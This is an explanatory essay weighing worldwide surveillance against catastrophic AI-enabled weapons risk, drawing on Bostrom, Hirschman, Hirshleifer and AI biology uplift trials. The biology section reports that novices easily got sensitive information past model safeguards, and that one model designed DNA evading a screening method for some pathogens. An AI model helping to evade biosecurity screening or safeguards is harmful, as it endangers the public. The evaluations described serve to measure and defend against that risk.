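# Loss of exit and outside checks under a single global surveillance system

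## The argument and the terms it uses

A single global surveillance system would monitor people in every country for one authority. No such system exists. Some writers on catastrophic risk discuss the idea because they expect technology, including AI, to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and they doubt that anything less than worldwide monitoring could stop every attack. The main objection is that if the authority abused the system, its victims would have nowhere to escape to and nobody outside its control to help them. People whom one government spies on and persecutes can sometimes escape it or get help from people it does not control.

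In a hypothetical case, a dissident organises strikes in an authoritarian state, and the security service has put spyware on her phone. She has several options, though all are poor. She can cross a border. A research group abroad can examine the phone and publish what it finds. A foreign court can hear her claim against the company that sold the spyware, and a rival government may take up her cause for its own reasons. If every state ran the same surveillance system, or obeyed whoever did, crossing the border would change nothing, because the police on the other side would have the same file. The researchers and judges would live under the authority she wants them to expose, and no rival government would remain. But that system might also catch a man two countries away who is growing a pathogen that could kill millions, and whom nobody is watching today.

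### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for monitoring on this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one.

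His main example is an alternative history of physics in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the alternative history, secrecy would have failed eventually, because scientists in other countries would have discovered the method themselves. No government could have removed all glass, metal and batteries from the world, and some people would have used the weapon for extortion, for revenge or to see what happened.

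Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold, which is well below extinction, because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

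The term "semi-anarchic default condition" describes the present world order as having three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, especially where vital security interests are involved. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

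Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the acts add up to devastation.
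- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who thought it worth using cause devastation by accident.

The case for mass surveillance rests mostly on Type-1 vulnerabilities. A technology can qualify as Type-1 by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary teams, each made up of five semi-skilled people working for a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world where such a team could produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if the team could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

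### Preventive policing and global governance

Restricting technology or changing what people want could in principle remove a vulnerability, but Bostrom expects little from either. Halting all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks it makes sense to slow particularly dangerous lines of research, but mainly to gain time.

On motives, he suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because it is uncertain how powerful a new weapon would be. Devastating civilization might take one attacker or thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving the pool of attackers shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5 to 10% of that range.

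Two remedies remain. *Preventive policing* is a state's capacity to intercept, with extremely high reliability, any person or small group preparing a gravely illegal act. *Global governance* is the capacity to solve the most serious problems among states and to hold states to the solution when they have strong reasons to defect. Preventive policing is the remedy for Type-1 threats. It does little about Type-2a threats, because a government with perfect control of its population could still launch a first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make wars between states worse. Some Type-1 threats would need both remedies, because a state might decline to police its own people. Bostrom regards even one such state as unacceptable when the threat is a sufficiently lethal pathogen.

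Bostrom sketches a form of very intensive policing, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, down to hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space. As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom made the names sound Orwellian on purpose, as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

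Bostrom says that if the cost of this system fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not his estimate of what the system would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, which was under 1% of output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over it at market exchange rates. He adds that the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The calculation leaves out the harm from abuse of the system, which is the point in dispute.

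The capacity for such surveillance might have to exist in advance, mostly switched off, because building it would take many years and the warning before an attack could be as short as hours or days, for instance if someone posted a usable recipe for a weapon online. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. Anyone judging a request for surveillance powers may therefore have to do so before there is clear evidence of the weapon that would justify them.

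Bostrom gives a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, but no overall verdict. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says the strength of his reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He names some dangers of such measures, including that a captured world government would be a single point of failure, but he deliberately does not weigh them. His practical suggestions are much milder: better tracking of key biological materials, customer checks by biotech suppliers, and background checks in certain laboratories. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios.

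### Exit, voice and outside checks

Two of the terms used to describe the dissident's position, *exit* and *voice*, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* described how people let down by an organisation can leave, or can stay and complain. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) applied the idea to governments. *Exit* here means leaving a state's reach, by emigrating or by moving one's data, money or work abroad. *Voice* means trying to change a government from within, by complaint, protest, vote or lawsuit.

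Exit can help even people who never leave, an idea Hirschman traces to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper instrument for moving money, because it kept rulers from seizing their merchants' wealth at will and so forced them to govern more wisely. In 1778 Turgot made a similar argument about emigration, predicting that the refuge America offered would oblige European governments to be just.

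Hirschman was less sure that this always happens. When dissenters emigrate, an authoritarian regime gets stronger in the short run, which is why some regimes deport their opponents. A government that fears losing too many people can also stop them from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall in 1961.

He expected owners of capital in the largest countries, who feel they have nowhere else to go, to put more effort into voice. Everybody might do the same under a worldwide regime, but those owners were free to organise and lobby. A system that records conversations and meetings would weaken voice as well as close off exit, because it lets the authorities break up a protest while its organisers are still planning it.

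The research group, the foreign court and the rival government in the dissident's case are each an *outside check*, meaning a person or body beyond a government's control that can expose, constrain or pressure it. Neither of the previous two terms covers them. Outside checks can help people who cannot leave and dare not speak, but the checks need somewhere to operate that the government does not control.

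The worry about losing exit and outside checks is older than electronic surveillance, and writers usually credit it to Immanuel Kant. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant prefers many independent states, even at some risk of war, to a merger under one power. He reasons that laws lose force as government expands, so that a "soulless despotism" ends in anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes this as a fear of a world government both all-powerful and powerless. Kant's passage does not mention refuge. Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024) finds a closer precedent for the modern worry elsewhere in Kant's writings: rulers with foreign competitors need wealth and must therefore allow some freedom, and a world state would lack that pressure.

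*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, contains the version of the argument that matters most for surveillance. When there are many states, citizens can flee a tyranny or other states can remove it, but rebels against a world government would have nowhere to hide. A Cato Institute essay likewise lists the end of emigration among the three main dangers of world government. The 2008 essay also includes a reply from the political theorist Daniel Deudney that states often justify repression by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have. That reply is weaker for a regime built to stop hidden plotters, because such a regime would always have an enemy to point to and could suspect anyone of being one.

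### Coverage, control and the routes to a single regime

The term "global surveillance" combines two properties that can exist separately. *Universal coverage* means that monitoring reaches every territory, whoever runs it. *Unitary control* means that one authority decides what to collect, who sees it and what happens next. A *single global regime* has both properties.

| | One authority decides | Several authorities decide |
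|---|---|---|
| **Every territory** | The High-tech Panopticon, run by a world government | A worldwide system that works only when several independent bodies consent, as in Bostrom's "structured transparency" |
| **Some territories** | East Germany's security service, which dominated surveillance at home but did not govern the countries people fled to | Today's national rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens, which differ between countries |

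Bostrom's case for policing depends on coverage, meaning that a plotter must not be able to find an unwatched place. Coverage does not require one body to hold all the recordings. The dissident's troubles come mostly from who controls the surveillance, since a country that watches its residents closely can still refuse to send her back.

Universal coverage and unitary control are hard to separate in practice. Universal coverage requires someone to deal with each *holdout state*, a state that stays outside the regime or refuses its rules. A body strong enough to compel every holdout state already has much of the power that unitary control requires.

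A single global regime could arise by treaty, if states set up a world authority with power over them all. One dominant power could also impose its system on everyone else. Bostrom says this second route would in theory be enough under his hypothesis, which does not require the means to be fully legitimate.

The remaining route is gradual. National systems could adopt common standards, pool their databases and honour each other's watchlists until they act as one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* cites the European Union as the usual model for this kind of integration, but notes that member states kept control of security and defence decisions. Surveillance belongs largely to that field, so the EU is a weaker precedent than it looks. The gradual route still deserves attention because it could happen without any single decision that a parliament or a public could refuse.

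Someone judging a proposal for worldwide monitoring can take the questions below in order. If the answer to the first is no, the case for universal coverage fails and the later comparison becomes much easier.

1. Does the threat require monitoring in every country, or would partial coverage reduce the risk nearly as much?
2. Which AI-enabled weapons, if any, are of the kind that requires it?
3. What have existing control regimes achieved while some states stayed outside them?
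4. How much protection do people now get from leaving, from researchers and journalists abroad, from foreign courts and regulators, and from rival states, and where does each of these fail?
5. Could a worldwide system preserve such checks through *federated monitoring*, in which several independent bodies run it and can check one another?
6. How does the risk of catastrophe without the system compare with the risk of lasting *capture*, in which control passes to people who use it to keep power or suppress opponents?

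## When one gap in coverage defeats the whole system

Whether monitoring most countries would be nearly as good as monitoring all of them depends on how the efforts of separate countries combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three rules for how individual contributions to a shared good can add up. If member *i* of a group contributes gᵢ, everyone receives an amount G, which follows one of these formulas:

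- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Minimum, or "weakest link": G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- Maximum, or "best shot": G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. Under the sum rule, one wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under the minimum rule, the wall is uneven and only its lowest point matters. Under the maximum rule, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

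Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes Hirshleifer's own example of the minimum rule, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of shore. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes the extra effort. Economists call a shared benefit like this flood protection a *weakest-link good*.

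Varian used the rules to study computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. In his model the system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts. A person who gains v when the system works, and whose effort x costs k per unit, chooses x to maximize P(F)v − kx. Under the sum rule, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the minimum rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member. The group can also stay at zero effort if each member expects the others to do nothing.

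When the effort required is a heavier burden for some members than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because any new member might be the one with the heaviest burden. Worldwide monitoring would need nearly 200 states to take part.

### Smallpox and polio

Disease eradication is the clearest real case of the minimum rule. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) gives the definition health officials used when they announced the end of smallpox in 1980: deliberate efforts have permanently reduced infections worldwide to zero, and no further measures are necessary.

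The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, calculates what share of its people each country must immunise for a disease to die out. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a vaccine has made a fraction p of the population immune, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new ones, and the disease dies out when that number falls below 1. The critical vaccination level is therefore 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so a country has to immunise about 83% of its people.

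Eradication requires every country to reach that level, that is, min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀. A high world average is not enough, because the disease survives in the country that falls short and spreads from there. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease later returned from South Africa.

The last country with a disease may have little reason to eliminate it. The country counts only its own benefit, although the whole world gains. Its risk also shrinks as other countries succeed, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. Barrett concludes that agreeing on the goal will not always be enough and that some campaigns would need international enforcement.

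Smallpox eradication came close to failing even though its benefits far exceeded its costs. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs, while Barrett's earlier paper gave a ratio of about 90. Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and the countries that had to help them were slow to pay. The World Health Organization (WHO) approved a first budget of just $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by a margin of two votes. Over the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett judges that success was not inevitable.

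The polio campaign began in 1988, and its organisers expected it to take 12 years. According to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, its missed deadlines and cost overruns have discouraged donors from backing a similar campaign against measles. Wild polio is still endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By late October 2026, Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases for the year, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health officials blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan announced its 12th case of the year on 4 December. Four of the 12 were in Bannu, a district where poor security has caused children to miss vaccination, Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports.

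These last gaps are expensive to close. The minutes of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) record a budget of $786 million for 2026. The WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014, and the Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* page shows that the emergency committee met for the 45th time in May 2026.

No government chose the gap in Bannu. A monitoring system would have similar gaps, because a state could join in good faith and still not control a valley where somebody has set up a laboratory. Money and outside help can close some of these gaps, as they did with smallpox, and neither requires coercing anyone.

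Worldwide surveillance would be harder to complete than disease eradication. Vaccinators can miss one person in six and still stop polio, because immune neighbours protect the rest, but watching a weapon-maker's neighbours gives no such protection. Eradication also ends, whereas monitoring would have to reach every country for as long as anyone knew how to make the weapon. The smallpox campaign is an encouraging precedent because it achieved universal coverage without putting one authority in control. National governments ran their own programmes with the WHO's help.

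### Bostrom's argument against opting out

Bostrom applies weakest-link reasoning to weapons, although he does not use Hirshleifer's term. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization whatever happened to them as a result. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. Punishment would not deter them even if the police were certain to catch every attacker afterwards, so the police would have to stop them before they attacked.

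Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. If one person could destroy it alone, reducing that number would make no difference unless it fell to zero.

He then supposes a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. A release anywhere would threaten every country. Bostrom infers that every state must keep its citizens under continuous surveillance or have some other safeguard that prevents misuse with virtually perfect reliability. If a state refuses because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy, he calls it "a delinquent member of the international community", however well it governs itself otherwise, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A strong enough global institution could compel it to comply.

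A dissident fleeing surveillance would most want to live in the holdout state that Bostrom describes, so a rule against holdouts would close the best refuges first.

His wording requires only a result from each state, so a country that could reliably prevent misuse by controlling laboratories or materials would meet this requirement without watching its citizens. His argument supports surveillance of everyone only where such narrower controls fail.

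Even universal agreement might not last. Bostrom warns that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

### A calculation with coverage and displacement

A simple calculation shows how much a gap matters. Suppose that one group somewhere in the world makes a capable attempt each year, meaning one that would succeed if nobody intervened. Let c be the share of attempts that take place in monitored territory, and d the share of those that the monitors intercept. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

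(1 − c) + c(1 − d)

The first term counts attempts in unmonitored places, and the second counts attempts that the monitors miss. Their sum simplifies to 1 − cd. A system that covers 95% of the world's people does not necessarily have c = 0.95, since plotters may be more common in the places it leaves out.

| Expected successes per year | Monitors intercept 90% | Monitors intercept 99% |
|---|---|---|
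| All attempts are in monitored territory | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95% are in monitored territory | 0.145 | 0.0595 |
| 95% at first, then half of these move out | 0.57 | 0.53 |

When monitors intercept 99% of the attempts they can see, the 5% gap raises successes from one a century to one every 17 years, an almost sixfold increase. When they intercept 90%, the gap matters much less in relative terms, raising successes from one every ten years to one every seven. Universal coverage therefore matters most when interception is nearly perfect. Bostrom's argument for including every state doesn't support a proposal for monitoring with mediocre detection, because most successful attacks would happen in places the monitors already cover.

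Closing the gap prevents about the same number of attacks in both cases, roughly one every 20 years, but how much that matters depends on the weapon. With 99% interception and no movement, covering 95% of attempts already prevents 94% of attacks, which would be excellent against a weapon that destroys one building. Even full coverage is not good enough against a weapon that can end civilization, because it leaves a 1% chance of a successful attack each year, and therefore about a 37% chance of getting through a century without one.

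These results assume that plotters stay where they are. *Displacement* is the movement of forbidden activity from monitored places to unmonitored ones. If half of the attempts in monitored territory move out, c falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and at 99% interception the expected number of successes rises to about 0.53 a year, nine times as many as if everyone had stayed. Better detection barely lowers this number, as the bottom row of the table shows. Even if only a tenth of the attempts move, successes rise to about 0.15 a year.

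Displacement also determines which of Hirshleifer's rules applies. If no plotters move, a version of the sum rule applies. Countries' efforts add up, each weighted by the number of plotters in that country, so a small holdout state with few plotters adds little risk. If every plotter can move freely to the least monitored country, only that country's interception rate matters, and the minimum rule applies. Reality lies between the two, because moving takes time and money, a plotter may lose suppliers and skilled colleagues, and crossing a border gives the police another chance to notice. The figure of one half is only an illustration.

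The calculation treats each success as equally bad and fixes the number of attempts. Bostrom's estimate about halving the residual allows instead for uncertainty over how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Applying the same method to monitoring, with the same range of three to six orders of magnitude, gives a similar picture:

- Full coverage with 99% interception would cut the number of successful attackers a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude, and so reduce Type-1 risk by 33 to 67%.
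- Coverage of 95% would reduce it by 20 to 41% if nobody moved.
- If half of the plotters moved out, the reduction would be only 5 to 9%, about what Bostrom expects from halving the residual.

On these assumptions partial coverage delivers about three-fifths of the benefit of full coverage, but displacement can take most of that away.

### Three assumptions behind the argument

Bostrom's argument requires near-perfect interception. He says its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the steps are, and whether the police can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. The last condition is hard to meet because plotters are so rare. If a system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 plotters, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities,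 the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to achieve that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

Even if nobody captures the system, the argument also depends on honest operators. If a monitoring system employed 10 million people and they were no different from everyone else, about ten of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. Any of them might be able to switch off an alert or hide a friend's laboratory, leaving a gap in a system that appeared to have complete coverage. Other officials could watch the operators, but somebody would have to watch those officials too.

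The third difficulty is state weapons programmes. A government that monitors its citizens perfectly can still build a pathogen in its own laboratory, and an employee can steal it or release it by accident. If one capable attempt in twenty comes from a state programme, watching every private citizen on earth raises c only to 0.95. To close that gap, somebody would have to inspect governments. Bostrom accepts this in his discussion of nuclear weapons, where he proposes inspections as intrusive as necessary and mentions that the global institution might keep nuclear weapons of its own. Such inspections and weapons would give the institution power over states as well as individuals, which would make its capture more dangerous.

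### Five tests for a proposal

Anyone judging a claim that monitoring must cover every country can put these questions to it:

1. *Can one event harm everyone?* Where damage builds up slowly from many small acts, some evasion is tolerable. Bostrom says this of his "worse global warming" scenario, in which governments could punish polluters after the fact and a few could escape. One release of a highly contagious pathogen leaves no such margin.
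2. *Can it start anywhere?* Some weapons would at first need rare skills or equipment. Bostrom thinks there could be several years in which only specialists in a particular type of laboratory could use a new biological technology. During that time it would make more sense to screen those specialists than to watch everyone.
3. *Are the inputs scarce?* A scarce input or supplier through which a dangerous activity must pass is a *chokepoint*, and guarding it can replace watching people. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are chokepoints for nuclear weapons. Scarcity can end, however, which is why Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers.
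4. *Can the activity relocate?* The proposal should estimate how many plotters would move and what moving would cost them. If they depend on equipment or colleagues that they cannot take along, a holdout state matters much less.
5. *Can defences absorb an attack?* Brooks points out that a resident of Anarchia can build a dyke all the way round their own land. On a square island with two owners, this means fortifying three sides instead of two, which costs half as much again, but the neighbour's neglect then does no harm. Most countries protect themselves from polio in this way, by vaccinating their own people while the virus circulates elsewhere. A shared sea wall would still be cheaper for the two owners together, so cooperation can be worthwhile even when safety does not depend on it.

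The case for compelling every state is strongest when the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are yes and the answers to the third and fifth are no. Real nuclear weapons don't meet all five conditions, because their materials are scarce. A contagious pathogen would meet them if amateurs could make it from ordinary supplies and no vaccine or quarantine could contain it. All five answers have to concern the same weapon. Otherwise, a proposal could combine the death toll of a pandemic with the ease of relocating a computer hacking operation, and justify universal coverage with a threat that does not exist.

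## Which AI-enabled weapons would need worldwide monitoring

Of the weapons that AI could bring within more people's reach, an engineered pathogen comes closest to the kind Bostrom's argument requires. One release could harm everyone, but whether an attack could start anywhere depends on how many people can make such a pathogen. Several groups have measured how much AI models help untrained people, and the results on written tasks differ greatly from those in laboratory work.

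### AI help for non-experts in biology

AI models can greatly help novices solve biology problems outside the lab. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact ratio.

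The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step lab instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). If one person in ten succeeded without AI, that increase in odds would mean about one in three succeeded with it.

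The effect nearly disappeared in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half of the participants could use the leading AI models with misuse filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

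So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The control group's result means that a few untrained people could already do this work with a search engine and some videos if somebody gave them the laboratory.

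*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that the models of 2025 were a large part of the problem. This later analysis drew on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes computer analysis and no manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right pieces and the right method, although the original study had credited 56 with the right choice. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41%, about double what the original count implied. Manual skill may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.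 They expect a new trial could find a bigger effect.

Some biologists think the manual barrier was never very strong. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the re-analysis, so the two pieces are not independent. The barrier may also matter less if machines take over the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out on its own.

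Test results for the newest models appear mostly in system cards, which the models' developers publish. In April 2026, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. People using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even someone with a perfect one would still be far from having a working virus.

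Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these kinds, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold because testing left some doubt about whether it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

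In one exercise, six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Other teams tried to plan an attack, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

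The judgment was the same for later models. In September, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 remained below the higher one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but complains that the company has never made clear what score would count as crossing the threshold. MCNAIR's outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, calls for larger human trials and risk assessments by independent bodies, which seems reasonable when a company is judging a product it wants to sell.

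Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, describes the increase in real-world risk as highly uncertain because making them involves practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

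That caution seems right. AI has removed much of the knowledge barrier, and the evidence that a lack of manual skill would stop people is weaker than it looked in early 2026. None of these trials tested whether a novice could obtain the materials and equipment, because the organisers either supplied them or asked only for a written plan. Controls on materials therefore matter more as expertise becomes easier to get.

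### DNA synthesis screening

A person who has no sample of a virus can try to build the virus from its genetic sequence, which requires synthetic DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, so someone can screen the orders.

A company that screens DNA orders uses software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A biologist reviews each match, because many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a legitimate use for the order. If it is not satisfied, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

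Most of this screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The share of companies that screen could be much lower. The 80% figure also overstates the protection, because a customer can try another company if one refuses. This kind of displacement is easier here than for almost any other activity in the coverage calculation, because the plotter doesn't have to travel.

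Benchtop synthesisers also weaken the chokepoint, because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory and no outside company sees each order. Current models produce short strands, and joining them into something longer takes skill. Manufacturers can vet their buyers and build screening into the machine, which would move the chokepoint from the DNA companies to them. That works only if every manufacturer does it and owners cannot switch the screening off.

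AI might also help people disguise a DNA order, and Anthropic tests its models for this. Mythos Preview could design DNA that would assemble correctly or DNA that would get past screening, but could not reliably design DNA that did both. Mythos 5 produced a workable design that evaded at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens. Screening still stops most attempts, but a system that met Bostrom's standard of near-perfect reliability would have to stop all of them.

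Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring every supplier to screen. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but privately funded customers could still buy elsewhere. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy in May 2025. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU.

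Closing these gaps would require worldwide coverage of DNA suppliers and machine makers, which is much less demanding than watching 8 billion people. It could still miss a thief who steals a pathogen from a freezer or a state laboratory that makes its own DNA. Anyone proposing universal surveillance to prevent biological attacks should explain why compulsory screening, tighter laboratory security and inspection of state programmes would not be enough. Most countries have not yet tried compulsory screening.

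### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks seem to be a stronger case for universal coverage because an attacker can work from any country, needs no rare materials and can move operations abroad in minutes. AI is also lowering the skill required. AISI found that models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete a task that normally takes more than ten years of experience. The length of tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

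But people can repair most of the damage. In June 2017, in the costliest cyberattack on record, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its whole network, then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. Maersk was partly lucky, because a power cut in Ghana had kept the only surviving copy of some essential data offline.

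Organisations can defend against cyberattacks without finding the attacker. Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft issued a fix for one of the flaws the attack used, and any organisation could install it without help from others. A software fix can reach most of the world's computers within days, whereas a vaccine takes months to manufacture and distribute.

The worrying exceptions are attacks that destroy physical equipment and attacks on software that nearly everybody uses. A large electrical transformer can take a year or more to replace, and a long enough power cut would kill many people. These cases justify stronger protection for power grids, hospitals and widely shared code, but they do little to justify monitoring everyone, which would create a database that capable hackers around the world would want to break into.

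### Armed drones

Autonomous drones differ from the other cases because they have to attack from near their targets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, since one person could launch very large numbers of them without a pilot for each. The parts are ordinary commercial goods, so there is no chokepoint comparable to enriched uranium. A workshop could build the drones in any country that ignored it.

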